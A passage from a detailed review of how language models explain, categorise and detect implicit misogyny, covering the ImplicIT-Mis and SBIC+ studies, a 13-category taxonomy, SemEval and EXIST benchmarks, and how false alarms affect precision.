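Llama3 never refused on ImplicIT-Mis, so its Italian recall is the same under either rule. Language alone doesn't explain the lack of refusals, because the 174 refusals in Muti's other experiment were also about Italian text. Mistral's scores are the same in both sets of results, so its requests for more context apparently still count as misses. They may account for part of its recall of 0.050 on the Italian comments, though the paper doesn't report how many there were.

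### Reading 300 explanations

Recall doesn't measure the quality of the warrants, so Muti and colleagues read 300 of them, 150 in each language. For Italian, they took Llama3's answers to the warrant prompt on the 150 comments that also had human explanations. For English, they took Mistral's answers to the assumption prompt on 150 random posts from SBIC+. Both prompts included worked examples. They counted an explanation as correct if it was plausible, even if others were plausible too.

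They judged 35 per cent of the Italian warrants and 52 per cent of the English assumptions correct. We can't attribute the difference to language, because the model, the prompt and the kind of post also differed.

The paper then gives several more percentages, and they don't fit together:

- It says that 32 per cent of the Italian warrants led to a correct label, as did valid assumptions in 50 per cent of the English cases.
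- It says that every correct Italian label came "for the wrong reasons", as did 37 per cent of the correct English ones.
- It concludes that the models failed to generate the implied assumption 68 per cent of the time in Italian and 50 per cent in English.

If about a third of the Italian comments had both a valid warrant and a correct label, the model cannot have got all its correct labels for the wrong reasons. The failure rates in the conclusion come from subtracting 32 and 50 from 100, but the shares of correct explanations were 35 and 52. The 2024 preprint by Muti and colleagues instead describes the 52 per cent as correct assumptions that led to a *wrong* label. Added to the 50 per cent that led to a right one, that makes 102 per cent. Muti repeats the published figures in her thesis without resolving the conflict.

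The error counts in the same paper allow a rough estimate of how many explanations were wrong. The paper reports 100 faulty answers in Italian and 74 in English, sorted by type. In three of the Italian answers and four of the English ones, the explanation was right but the label was wrong. Excluding these leaves 97 wrong explanations in Italian and 70 in English.

| | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|
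| Explanations read | 150 | 150 |
| Wrong explanation | 97 | 70 |
| Right explanation | 53 (35%) | 80 (53%) |
| Right explanation and right label | 50 (33%) | 76 (51%) |

These shares are close to the reported 35 and 32 per cent for Italian and 52 and 50 per cent for English, so most likely about a third of the Italian answers and half of the English ones were right in both respects.

On this reading, a model that found a valid warrant nearly always gave the right label. The paper is right to conclude that a correct explanation does not necessarily lead to a correct label, but this mismatch occurred in only seven of about 133 cases.

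The opposite failure, a right label with a wrong explanation, was much more common. If Llama3 labelled 72.5 per cent of these 150 Italian comments correctly, as it did in the whole corpus, it got about 109 right. Only about 50 of those came with a valid warrant, so more than half of the correct labels had a wrong explanation. The same calculation for Mistral in English gives about a quarter, somewhat below the 37 per cent in the paper. These are estimates, since the paper does not give recall for the 300 posts, but they support its main finding that a right label does not show that the model found the right warrant.

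These results do not support the stronger claim that the models showed "no reasoning skills". A model with none would be unlikely to write a valid assumption for half of the English posts, although a generic stereotype about women will sometimes fit by chance.

### Scores that missed the errors

Muti and colleagues also compared the models' explanations with human ones using BERTScore and BLEU, and the results were much more favorable. In English, every combination of model and prompt got a BERTScore between 0.812 and 0.830, which they took to mean that the models' explanations matched the human ones in content. But Mistral's English assumptions scored 0.823, and nearly half of the ones they read were wrong.

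As with the human explanations, shared vocabulary can raise the score of a wrong answer. If a moderator received "women are irrational" as the warrant for the hiring sentence, the verdict would be correct, but the moderator would have the wrong reason for it.

The Italian scores were lower, from 0.570 to 0.601, compared with 0.685 between the human annotators. That difference is at least in the expected direction, since Llama3's Italian warrants were mostly wrong. But the Italian scores aren't comparable with the English ones, because the standard BERTScore software uses a different language model for each language.

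Llama3's BLEU score of 0.871 for its English warrants looks implausible. It is about twice the 0.437 that the human annotators got with each other in Italian, yet the same warrants got only 0.060 on ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The researchers noticed that the models wrote at greater length than people did, which would explain the low ROUGE-L score. But that should also have lowered BLEU, because a long answer contains many word runs that a short reference lacks. The two scores are hard to reconcile unless the researchers calculated BLEU in an unusual way.

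### Seven kinds of error

Muti and colleagues sorted the faulty answers into seven types.

| Type | What went wrong | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong inference | Anything that fits no other type | 42 | 34 |
| Lack of reference | The model did not know the person mentioned | 17 | 0 |
| Figurative language | The model missed a metaphor | 14 | 1 |
| Opposite intention | The explanation contradicts the message | 12 | 9 |
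| Wrong translation | The model misread the Italian, including dialect and slang | 10 | Not applicable |
| Denial of misogyny | The explanation was right but the label was "no" | 3 | 4 |
| Sarcasm and irony | The model took a joke literally | 2 | 26 |

The two columns differ mostly because the corpora differ. SBIC+ is full of jokes, which explains its 26 errors of sarcasm. In one, a husband complains that his wife objects to being called a "sandwich making machine". Mistral's output described the text as a personal interaction that made no generalisation about women, but the name depends on the generalisation that a wife's job is to make food.

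The Italian comments often mention public figures or use figures of speech. One comment about a singer says that Pozzi was better because, although she did not sing, the job was the same. Moana Pozzi was a famous porn actress, so the comment insinuates that the singer is promiscuous. Llama3 wrote that Pozzi was the better singer. This error comes more from missing knowledge than from bad reasoning, because finding the warrant requires knowing who Pozzi was. Another error involved a wrong translation. Someone called a woman "the midnight whine", and Llama3 explained the phrase in terms of witches and the witching hour.

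The largest and least informative error type is "wrong inference", a catch-all that covers 42 of the 100 Italian errors and 34 of the 74 English ones. Muti and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to spurious correlations and to stereotypes the models had learned in training. They may be right, but they did not test this explanation. The study has no check comparable to Niven and Kao's mirrored test, such as changing who a comment is about and seeing whether the warrant changes too.

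Some of the marking is also debatable. One answer marked as a wrong inference is about the bus driver's joke from SBIC+. The model answered that the text contains no assumptions about women or gender, which seems right because the joke never shows that the ex is a woman.

The example for denial of misogyny is a post that asks whether make-up gives women an unfair advantage over men in attractiveness. The model wrote that women "are judged and valued primarily based on their physical appearance" and then labelled the post not misogynous. The researchers accepted the explanation and faulted the label. But a feminist could write the model's sentence as a criticism of society, and then the label follows from it. The post seems to assume that women have it easier than men, and the model did not say so.

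In a third case, from the preprint, Muti and colleagues illustrate opposite intention with a remark that blames women for being raped. The model wrote that women have control over whether it happens. The remark depends on that belief, so the model identified the warrant correctly. In the published version, Muti and colleagues replaced the example and changed the definition. They wrote in the preprint that these explanations "tend to support the message", and in the published paper that they tend to contradict it. The counts stayed at 12 and 9. If a few of the errors are correct answers, the models did slightly better than the paper reports.

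### When an explanation spoiled a correct label

Muti and colleagues also read 50 posts in each language that Llama3 had labelled correctly without an explanation but mislabelled once it had to reason about them. The model tended to turn a remark about a woman into a remark about people in general.

For example, one Italian comment calls someone an anorexic liar. Llama3's explanation was that anorexia is a negative condition, that lying is negative behaviour, and that the text was not misogynous because anorexia affects both men and women. Anorexia does affect both, but the comment uses the feminine form *anoressica*, so it is addressed to a woman and the explanation supports the wrong label.

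These cases show that explaining can turn a correct label into a wrong one, but not how often it does, because the researchers chose only cases where this had happened. They did not look at posts that went from wrong to right, though there must have been some. In Italian, Llama3 labelled about 15 fewer comments correctly with the warrant prompt than with labels alone. If all 50 Italian cases came from the warrant prompt, at least 35 other comments must have gone from wrong to right.

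Muti ran a similar two-step experiment on a corpus that also contains harmless tweets, so a model that answered yes to everything would not score well. Llama3-8B first judged whether an ambiguous word in an Italian tweet was an insult. It then judged whether the tweet was misogynous, either with or without its first answer in the prompt. Adding the first answer lowered macro-F1 from 0.69 to 0.60 on the whole corpus of 1,200 tweets, but raised it from 0.55 to 0.58 on the smaller test portion.

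The fine-tuned ALBERTo did the same two steps on the test portion, and its score rose from 0.68 to 0.75 or 0.77, depending on how Muti added the first answer. On the first step, ALBERTo had a macro-F1 of 0.82, against 0.58 for Llama3. Muti suggests that Llama3's first answers, which included refusals and wrong explanations, were too noisy to help. This fits the results on warrants fairly well, since an intermediate step helps if it is usually right but does little for a model that gets it wrong two times in three.

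By contrast, the survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) reports that writing out the reasoning before the verdict significantly improves performance on nuanced datasets, compared with asking for the verdict directly. This is compatible with the less optimistic view if the gain depends on how well the model reasons.

### Tests on other models

Muti and colleagues conclude that large language models lack the reasoning abilities needed to understand highly implicit misogynistic statements. That conclusion is too broad, because they tested only two small models, from 2023 and 2024, which are now far behind the best ones. Model size does seem to matter for this kind of reasoning. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) examined more than 27,000 chains of thought that five models wrote in tests of gender bias. The three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reasoned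 correctly less often than the two with 32 billion. But even a logically correct chain sometimes ended in a biased answer.

Crescenzi and colleagues came closest to repeating the 2024 test. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a slightly newer model of the same size, and an assumption-first prompt very similar to the old one, again with only misogynous examples. Recall rose from 0.480 to 0.838 on ImplicIT-Mis and from 0.616 to 0.966 on SBIC+.

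The new prompt told the model it was "a classifier for implicit misogyny", and the English version required an answer in a fixed format with a field for the assumption. These changes may have stopped the model from skipping that step, as Llama3 had done, but they may also have made it more likely to find misogyny. A version of Llama with only one billion parameters, an eighth of the size, reached 0.754 in Italian and up to 0.944 in English. So small a model seems unlikely to have correctly interpreted 94 per cent of the English posts when the 2024 model had managed 72 per cent at best. A greater tendency to answer yes is a simpler explanation, and it can't be ruled out because the corpus contains only misogynous posts.

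The explanations improved much less than the labels. Two experts rated explanations for 100 posts in each language on a scale from 0 to 2, where 1 means partly right. Without outside knowledge, the Italian explanations averaged 0.590 and the English ones 1.345. The Italian prompts included the headline of the news article, and with it the model found close to nine in ten of the misogynous comments, but its average explanation still fell short of partly right. The 100 posts were not a random sample, because the team favoured posts for which it had found the most background material.

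*HateXScore* (2026) finds a similar gap across several models and datasets. On openly hateful posts, almost all the models gave a clear verdict, but only some backed it with reasons grounded in the text. On implicit posts, the models' explanations varied more in quality. The study argues that traditional metrics cannot reflect the quality of the reasoning.

Stronger models still answer yes too often. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra was the best of the language models at detecting sexism in Arabic comments, but it labelled many harmless ones sexist. Giving it the annotators' narrower definition of sexism cut these false alarms by only about 13 per cent. On ImplicIT-Mis or SBIC+, which contain no harmless posts, the same tendency would have raised its score.

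## Naming the kind of misogyny behind a post

People had to read the explanations in the 2024 test one by one, because a valid warrant can take many forms and the automatic scores missed most of the errors. In 2025, Muti and colleagues replaced free-text answers with a choice from 13 categories, such as victim blaming and double standards. A program can compare these choices with those of human annotators, which makes it easier to test many models.

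### Thirteen categories

Muti and colleagues call the categories "social dynamics", meaning patterns of power and expectation in how a society treats women. They first read posts and listed recurring behaviours, then refined the list using feminist and gender research on each behaviour.

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Derogatory treatment | Belittling women's feelings or experiences |
| Male-dominated power structure | Men having control over women's decisions |
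| Conservative limits on freedom | Criticising women who depart from traditional roles |
| Beauty standards | Expectations about how women should look |
| Mocking | Ridicule through jokes, sarcasm or irony |
| Stereotyping | Oversimplified or unfounded beliefs about women |
| Whataboutism | Changing the subject from women's problems, for example to male victims |
| Double standards | Judging the same behaviour differently in women and men |
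| Victim blaming | Holding a victim responsible, usually for a sexual assault |
| Aggressive and violent attitude | Threats and hostility |
| Dismissal of feminism | Denying that inequality exists, or attacking feminists |
| Sexual objectification | Reducing a person to their body or sexual appeal |
| Centrality of gender distinction | Insisting that biological sex settles who is a woman and how she should behave |

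The categories are supposed to name the assumption behind a post, not its form. Body shaming, for example, is a form, and the assumption behind it is that women ought to look a certain way. One example in the guidelines is the remark "True beauty is something else, not this trashy plastic", which implies that women who have had plastic surgery are not beautiful. It belongs under beauty standards because the writer accepts only natural looks, and under conservative limits because the writer is telling women not to have surgery.

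The list does not always follow this principle. Mocking, whataboutism and aggression describe what a writer does, and a mocking post can rest on almost any assumption. The categories are also broader than warrants. The hiring sentence would probably go under stereotyping, and a moderator would learn from that label that the remark relies on a stereotype, but not that the stereotype is about women's qualifications.

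### How far the annotators agreed

Six linguists with expertise in gender issues, three for each language, labelled 400 comments from ImplicIT-Mis and 500 posts from SBIC+. They could give a post several categories and gave two on average. They also marked the words that prompted each choice.

After an hour's training, the annotators tried the categories on a pilot set of 50 posts. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.460 for English and 0.339 for Italian. They then discussed the difficult cases and labelled the remaining posts separately. Muti and colleagues do not report agreement after the discussion, so these figures measure agreement among people who had just learned the scheme.

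The final datasets keep every category that any annotator chose, because experts who disagree may both be right. As with the explanations for ImplicIT-Mis, this keeps annotators' mistakes as well as alternative readings. It also makes the test harder, because a model must find all of a post's categories to reach full recall.

About 22 per cent of the English labels are mocking, while the Italian ones lean more towards conservative limits (14 per cent) and beauty standards (12 per cent). Muti and colleagues interpret this as a cultural difference. The sources of the posts are a simpler explanation, since SBIC+ is full of jokes and ImplicIT-Mis consists mostly of replies to news articles.

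### Scores close to guessing

Muti and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, and eight open models, which the paper describes as having about seven or eight billion parameters. They chose their prompt after trying about 100 wordings. They dropped one Italian model, LLaMAntino, because 82 per cent of its answers contained no usable category.

The main score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the 13 categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. The table gives the scores of the stronger models. The few-shot prompt had one example for each category, and the last version included the annotators' full guidelines.

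| | English, zero-shot | English, few-shot | English, guidelines | Italian, zero-shot | Italian, few-shot | Italian, guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.134 | 0.110 | 0.115 | 0.216 | 0.138 | 0.116 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.091 | 0.116 | 0.164 | 0.105 | 0.139 | 0.176 |
| Minerva-7B (Italian only) | – | – | – | 0.197 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.045 | – | – | 0.155 | – | – |
| Always the two commonest categories | 0.078 | – | – | 0.063 | – | – |
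| Random choice | 0.077 | – | – | 0.072 | – | – |

GPT-4o-mini had the best zero-shot scores in both languages. Five of the seven models tested in English did worse than guessing. The paper's text gives GPT-4o-mini's 0.115 with the guidelines as the best English score, but Qwen reached 0.164 with the same prompt.

Examples and guidelines made GPT-4o-mini worse and Qwen better. Qwen's improvement may not be real, though, because its zero-shot F1 differs between two tables. The main table gives 0.091 and 0.105 for the two languages, but the per-category scores in an appendix average about 0.17 in both, almost the same as Qwen's scores with guidelines. One of the tables must be wrong, and if it is the main one, the guidelines did almost nothing for Qwen.

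In English, six of the seven models, all except Qwen, scored exactly zero on the same eight categories, including stereotyping and dismissal of feminism. This is strange because even random choices would sometimes be right, and dismissal of feminism makes up about 12 per cent of the English labels. GPT-4o-mini did use that category, since another table shows six cases in which the word "feminism" appeared in both the post and the category it chose.

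Mismatched category names could explain the zeros. The six models scored on the four categories that have the same name in the English prompt and in the results: victim blaming, whataboutism, sexual objectification, and aggressive and violent attitude. The names of the other nine differ, sometimes by a single letter ("double standards" in the prompt, "double standard" in the results), and the models' only score on those was GPT-4o-mini's 0.60 for mocking. Muti and colleagues converted variant names to the correct ones, but the pattern suggests that the conversion sometimes failed. If so, the English scores understate what the models could do, and the better Italian results are weak evidence of a difference between the two languages.

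There is also no human score to compare with the models'. Scoring one annotator's labels against the others' would have shown what macro-F1 is reasonable to expect on a task where trained linguists often disagree.

### Guidelines and larger models

*Using psychological theory to ground guidelines for the annotation of misogynistic language* (Deligianni, Horne and Doumas, 2026) tested guidelines on three much larger open models, including Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The models only had to say whether a Reddit post was misogynistic. On the researchers' own dataset, a summary of their guidelines raised F1 for two of the models and lowered it for Llama. F1 stayed between 0.40 and 0.65 with or without the summary, although the human annotators had agreed with a kappa of 0.68. All three models did worse with guidelines that another team had written for a different dataset than with no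 guidelines. So these models do follow the definition in the prompt, and a definition that doesn't match the labels can lower their performance.

*Beyond Binary Classification* (2026), a study of sexism in social media videos, found that larger models were also better than smaller ones at naming the type of sexism, though all of them did worse at this than at deciding whether a video was sexist.

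Subtle types of misogyny are harder for models to identify than open ones. *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026) compared four models with human labels on hostile sexism, which portrays women as a threat or a burden, and benevolent sexism, which praises them for keeping to traditional roles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a kappa of 0.543 on hostile sexism and 0.463 on benevolent sexism, and GPT-5 had 0.512 and 0.471. The other two models also agreed less with the human labels on benevolent sexism.

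In *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media*, Gajewska (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.3 sort Facebook comments about a Polish celebrity into misogyny, stereotyping and neutral. On 100 comments that an expert labelled independently, GPT-5.5 reached a kappa of 0.60 and Grok-4.3 reached 0.53. Both models matched the finished dataset better when Gajewska merged misogyny with stereotyping. That comparison is partly circular, because the dataset keeps the models' label wherever the two agreed.

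These are respectable scores for two or three categories. Nobody in these studies has given the newest models all 13.

### Choosing a category for its words

Muti and colleagues found that the models tended to choose categories associated with a post's words rather than its meaning. One model labelled the Italian comment "You can't blame them for being stupid" as victim blaming, although it mentions no victim. The model probably did so because the Italian words for "blame" and "blaming" share a root. "Blame" is a spurious cue here, much as "not" was for BERT in the test on warrants.

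To measure this, they counted the words that GPT-4o-mini's chosen categories shared with the posts. With words reduced to their stems, the zero-shot test produced only 54 matches in 500 English posts and 23 in 400 Italian posts. Nearly half the English matches were "male" or "women", which are bound to appear in posts about women. A match isn't necessarily a mistake either, since a post that sneers at feminism may well contain the word.

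So shared words can explain only a small part of the errors. Looser associations may explain more, but the count doesn't measure them. To test this directly, researchers could rename the categories, for example by calling victim blaming "holding the injured person responsible", and check whether the model's choices change. The same problem seems to affect free explanations, because Crescenzi and colleagues found in 2026 that some of their model's explanations picked up on a word in the post but missed the post's point.

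### Categories against explanations

Muti and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini work out the assumption behind a post before choosing categories. They judged both answers by hand for 100 posts in each language.

| | English | Italian |
|---|---|---|
| Category and explanation both right | 57 | 46 |
| Only the category right | 7 | 15 |
| Only the explanation right | 19 | 16 |
| Neither right | 17 | 23 |

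These results look much better than the F1 scores because the marking was much more lenient. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one right category, however many wrong ones it also listed.

In many of the posts where both answers were right, the misogyny was fairly open. A subtler one was a joke that asks what the "e" in "woman" stands for and answers "equal". There is no "e" in "woman", so the joke denies that women are equal. GPT-4o-mini wrote that the word does not genuinely represent equality, and chose dismissal of feminism as the kind of misogyny.

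In another joke, someone says hi to a feminist and ends up with a court date. GPT-4o-mini chose a correct category, but its explanation missed the implication that feminists treat an ordinary greeting as harassment. A test of categories alone would have counted this as a success. Among posts with a correct category, the explanation was wrong for 7 of 64 in English and 15 of 61 in Italian.

Muti and colleagues conclude that the explanations were more accurate than the categories, especially in English, where the scores were 76 and 64. But they also say that seven of the English posts marked wrong only on category had a defensible category. Counting those as right would raise the category score to 71. In Italian the two scores were nearly equal, at 62 and 61.

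The explanations were often vague. For posts about men controlling women, GPT-4o-mini wrote phrases like "dependent on men", which are hard to mark right or wrong. Asking for a category makes the model give a definite answer that a program can mark. An explanation can show whether the model understood the point, but only if a person reads it. Muti and colleagues recommend asking for both, which seems right, since each kind of answer showed errors that the other did not.

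### A taxonomy drafted by a model

Ailneni and Harabagiu (2025), in *Automatically Discovering How Misogyny is Framed on Social Media*, also paired categories with statements, but they had GPT-4o draft both. They used MAMI, a collection of 11,000 memes that annotators had labelled for stereotyping, objectification, shaming and violence. The annotators agreed poorly (Fleiss' kappa of 0.337), so Ailneni and Harabagiu looked for a method that didn't depend on those labels.

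For each misogynous meme, GPT-4o named the problem and wrote a "frame", a sentence stating the belief behind it. Frames under stereotyping include "Women are irrational and use zodiac signs to justify their behavior" and the belief that women are only suited to running the kitchen. These are close to the general beliefs that the 2024 study called warrants. The hiring sentence could be filed under stereotyping with the frame "women are less qualified than men", which would give a moderator the specific belief as well as the category.

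GPT-4o produced 9,192 frames and 224 problem names. Ailneni and Harabagiu checked the names by searching for academic papers that used them in connection with misogyny. They then had GPT-4o replace 48 unsuitable names and merge 77 that were close in meaning to others. That left 99 problems, which GPT-4o arranged in 11 hierarchies. Merging paraphrases cut the frames to 758.

Some of the unsuitable names reflected the meme's point of view. One meme asks whether women who enjoy certain media hadn't complained about "unrealistic depictions of women". GPT-4o named the problem "hypocrisy", which is what the meme accuses women of. The corrected name is "misunderstanding feminism". A moderation system that made this mistake would repeat the insult when explaining why the post was insulting.

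Three female graduate students judged the reasoning sound for 91 per cent of the 758 frames and the wording clear for 92 per cent. Each frame counted once, however many memes it covered, so these figures measure the quality of the list, not how often GPT-4o gave a meme the right frame. Accepting a reasonable answer is also easier than arriving at it independently, as Muti and colleagues asked their annotators and models to do.

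On MAMI's test set, the method reached an F1 of 0.885 in identifying misogynous memes, compared with 0.834 for the best system in the 2022 competition. On the four original labels it reached 0.745, compared with 0.731, a small gain for a much newer model. With all 11 hierarchies as labels it scored 0.812, and Ailneni and Harabagiu infer that misogyny is easier to identify when more of its forms are known. But the MAMI annotators labelled only four of those forms, and the paper describes no human labels for the other seven. If GPT-4o also supplied the reference answers, the 0.812 mostly measures GPT-4o's consistency with itself.

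## Tests that include harmless posts

Muti and colleagues built ImplicIT-Mis and SBIC+ from misogynous posts only, so these datasets can't measure false alarms, which are harmless posts that a system wrongly flags. False alarms matter to moderators because most online posts are harmless, so even a modest error rate on them can produce more wrong flags than right ones.

### What false alarms do to precision

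Suppose a site receives 1,000 posts, of which 50 are misogynous. A detector with a recall of 90 per cent finds 45 of them. If it also flags 20 per cent of the 950 harmless posts, that adds 190 false alarms. A moderator then has to read 235 flagged posts, of which only 45 are misogynous, a precision of 19 per cent. On a corpus of misogynous posts alone, the same detector would score 90 per cent.

Accuracy, the share of all posts labelled correctly, is misleading here too. The detector labels 805 of the 1,000 posts correctly, while one that never flags anything labels 950 correctly. Macro-F1 is fairer because it gives the two classes equal weight. The detector's F1 is 0.32 on the misogynous posts and 0.89 on the harmless ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.60. The one that never flags anything has a macro-F1 of 0.49.

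Precision also depends on how common misogyny is in the test. *SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Kirk, Yin and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that abuse could make up as little as 0.1 or 1 per cent of real online content, and sexism is only part of that. The paper's own test set is 24 per cent sexist because its creators searched for sexist posts. The table shows results for the same detector on 10,000 posts at four rates of misogyny.

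| Misogynous posts | Found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 (24%) | 2,160 | 1,520 | 59% |
| 500 (5%) | 450 | 1,900 | 19% |
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 1,980 | 4% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 9 | 1,998 | 0.4% |

A detector's precision on a benchmark therefore can't be carried over to a live site. The share of harmless posts it flags carries over better, but still depends on what those posts are like, since a recipe is easier to recognize as harmless than an argument about maternity leave.

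### SemEval-2023 Task 10

For Task 10 of SemEval 2023, part of a yearly series of language processing competitions, Kirk and colleagues collected 10,000 posts each from Reddit and Gab. They chose posts in six ways so that the set would not depend on a single keyword list. One method selected posts on which an existing toxicity classifier and the team's own sexism classifier disagreed sharply. Three annotators from a trained group of 19 women labelled each post, and experts settled disagreements.

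The task has three levels. Level A classifies posts as sexist or not sexist. Level B sorts sexist posts into four categories: threats, derogation (open insults and demeaning descriptions), animosity (subtle sexism, stereotypes and casual use of gendered slurs) and prejudiced discussion (denying discrimination or justifying it). Level C divides these into 11 finer types. Only level A measures false alarms, because the test sets for the other two contain only sexist posts.

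The later scores in the table come from Alajmi and Pergola (2025). *When in Doubt, Consult* presents their detector, which sends uncertain cases to a debate between language models playing different experts. In their comparison, this detector scores best on levels A and B, while the method of Sahrish Khan and colleagues, who generated extra training examples, scores best on level C.

| Macro-F1 | A: sexist or not | B: four categories | C: 11 types |
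|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest answer | 0.431 | 0.159 | 0.032 |
| GPT-5.2, zero-shot | 0.731 | 0.454 | 0.338 |
| Best system in 2023 | 0.875 | 0.733 | 0.561 |
| Best later system | 0.921 | 0.742 | 0.602 |

GPT-5.2 was at a disadvantage on level A because it was only prompted to classify the text as sexist or not, with no definition, while the other systems had learned from thousands of labelled posts. Its score is weak evidence of how well it could do with the annotators' guidelines.

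### Implicit sexism within the overall score

A level A score of 0.92 does not show how well a system handles implicit sexism. Kirk and colleagues found that the ten best systems of 2023 all mislabelled the same 162 of the 4,000 test posts. About 100 of these were sexist posts that the systems missed, and 62 were harmless posts that they flagged. Animosity made up the largest share of the missed posts, 41 per cent, which Kirk and colleagues attribute to its implicit language.

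That share partly reflects how common animosity is. Dividing the misses by the number of test posts in each category gives a different order.

| Category | Test posts | Missed by all ten systems | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudiced discussion | 94 | 16 | 17% |
| Animosity | 333 | 41 | 12% |
| Threats | 89 | 9 | 10% |
| Derogation | 454 | 34 | 7% |

The animosity category is also a poor stand-in for implicit sexism, since 182 of its 333 posts were included for casual slurs and insults. The hiring sentence would probably fall under prejudiced discussion, the category the systems missed most often. One of that category's two types is support for discrimination against women as a group, and in the published example someone defends male leadership in boardrooms as efficient.

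Two of the researchers then read 100 of the 162 posts. They judged that the annotators had mislabelled 24, nine of which were grey areas where more context could change the answer. The other 76 were real errors by the systems. Of these, 52 were missed sexism, including compliments that belittle and a joke about a smart car that won't start with the wife in the driving seat. The remaining 24 were false alarms, in which the systems flagged people speaking out against sexism, neutral descriptions of anti-feminist groups, and complaints about one woman's behaviour.

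In HatEval, an earlier SemEval competition on hate against women and immigrants, 89 per cent of the errors by the top three systems were false alarms. Kirk and colleagues think the balance of errors shifted in their own dataset because it contains more subtle sexism. If so, the kind of error a system typically makes depends partly on which posts the test includes.

### EXIST and posts that criticise sexism

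The EXIST competition has run every year since 2021, in English and Spanish. *Overview of EXIST 2025* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2025) describes nine tasks, three each for tweets, memes and TikTok videos. Systems had to decide whether an item was sexist, what its author intended, and which of five categories it belonged to. The 10,034 tweets came from searches for several hundred expressions, some often used to belittle women and others less tied to sexism.

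EXIST labels a tweet "sexist" if it is sexist itself, describes a sexist situation, or criticises sexist behaviour. One example is a passenger's account of waking on the subway to find a stranger's hand on their leg. Flagging this tweet is correct under EXIST's rules, but a moderator who removed it would be silencing a victim. In Kirk and colleagues' data, a post that only criticises sexism counts as harmless, so the same flag would be an error there. EXIST's question about intention separates direct sexism from reports and criticism, so it is more useful for moderation than the "sexist" label.

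Six people labelled each tweet, and the ordinary score includes only tweets where more than three of them chose the same answer. This excludes tweets that split three to three, which are likely to include many whose meaning depends on assumptions the reader supplies. EXIST therefore also runs a "soft" evaluation, which compares a system's probabilities with the share of annotators who gave each answer. According to *Beyond Text*, the system that came first in that evaluation in 2025 added live web search results to each post.

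The official measure is the Information Contrast Measure, or ICM. For a post with the correct labels *g* and the system's labels *s*,

*ICM = 2·IC(s) + 2·IC(g) − 3·IC(s ∪ g)*

where IC is information content, which is higher for rarer labels. If the system is exactly right, *s* and *g* are the same and the score is IC(*g*). If it adds a wrong label to the correct ones, the combined set holds more information than the correct labels alone, and the score falls below IC(*g*). Confusing a sexist post with a harmless one costs more than confusing two kinds of sexism, a distinction that F1 ignores.

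The best competition entry on tweets in 2025, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, reached an F1 of 0.817 on the sexist class. GPT-5.2, again with a one-line prompt, reached 0.704 on the same test. The 2026 edition dropped tweets and kept 8,294 memes and short videos. Its organisers recorded volunteers' brain activity, heart rate and eye movements as they viewed the items, and gave these data to the competitors. The 122 teams submitted 1,306 sets of answers. The question about a meme's intention has two possible answers, direct and judgemental, and applies only to memes already labelled sexist. *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026* (2026) therefore describes a system that answers the questions in order.

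### Over-sensitive language models

Language models can fail in the opposite way from the systems Kirk and colleagues studied. In *Don't Go To Extremes*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-2-7b, Mixtral-8x7b and GPT-3.5-Turbo on the Implicit Hate Corpus, SBIC and ToxiGen. They used five kinds of prompt, each with six worked examples.

Llama-2 and Mixtral usually had much higher recall than precision on the first two datasets, because they flagged many harmless posts that mentioned a sensitive group or topic. One such post is a plain news headline about vandals attacking the Maryland home of black women. The models did much better on ToxiGen, whose harmless examples seldom combine a vulnerable group with a troubling subject. GPT-3.5-Turbo was more balanced, with precision slightly higher than recall.

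For Mixtral on the Implicit Hate Corpus, recall exceeded precision by 20 to 50 percentage points, depending on the prompt. These gaps are hard to compare between datasets because precision changes with the share of hateful posts. The detector in the worked example has a gap of 71 points when 5 per cent of posts are misogynous, 31 points when 24 per cent are, and none when two-thirds are. A detector's results on the headline and similar posts are better evidence of over-sensitivity than the size of the gap.

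Llama-2 was fairly balanced on all three datasets only when the prompt asked for an explanation along with the answer. This slightly favours asking for explanations, though no prompt was best for every model.

### An Italian test full of ambiguous words

*Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (Nissim, Croce and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of four open models on 22 sets of tasks. In one set, the models judged whether tweets were misogynous. Each model first judged whether a particular word in the tweet was an insult, and then judged the whole tweet with its first answer in the prompt.

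Llama 3.1 70B missed only 22 misogynous tweets but wrongly flagged 581 harmless ones. The tweets come from Muti, Ruggeri and colleagues (2024), in *PejorativITy*, the corpus that Muti also used for the two-step experiment in her thesis. It has 397 misogynous tweets and 803 harmless ones, which gives these results:

| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Misogynous tweets | 375 | 22 |
| Harmless tweets | 581 | 222 |

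Recall was 94 per cent and precision 39 per cent. Flagging all 1,200 tweets would have given a precision of 33 per cent.

Muti and her co-authors searched for tweets containing one of 24 words that have both an innocent and an insulting meaning, such as the Italian words for "whale", "goose" and "witch". A system that treats these words as signs of misogyny will therefore raise false alarms throughout the corpus. In 190 of the harmless tweets, the word is insulting but the tweet is not misogynous, for example because it targets a man or because the writer is telling a friend that she is not a whale. These cases are difficult, but they account for at most 190 of the 581 false alarms, so the word was innocent in at least 391. One of those tweets describes a fried dessert filled with fresh cheese and "slightly sour cream", where the word for "sour" can also mean a bitter woman.

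The data are only part of the explanation, because the model could tell what the word meant but did not use that meaning when it judged the tweet. On the first step, deciding whether the word was an insult, it had a macro-F1 of 0.868. On the second step, calling a tweet misogynous whenever the word is truly an insult would score 0.83. Using the model's own first-step answers, which were slightly less accurate than the true labels, would have scored somewhat lower, but still far above the 0.489 it achieved. Without the first answer in the prompt, it had scored 0.409, about the same as never flagging anything.

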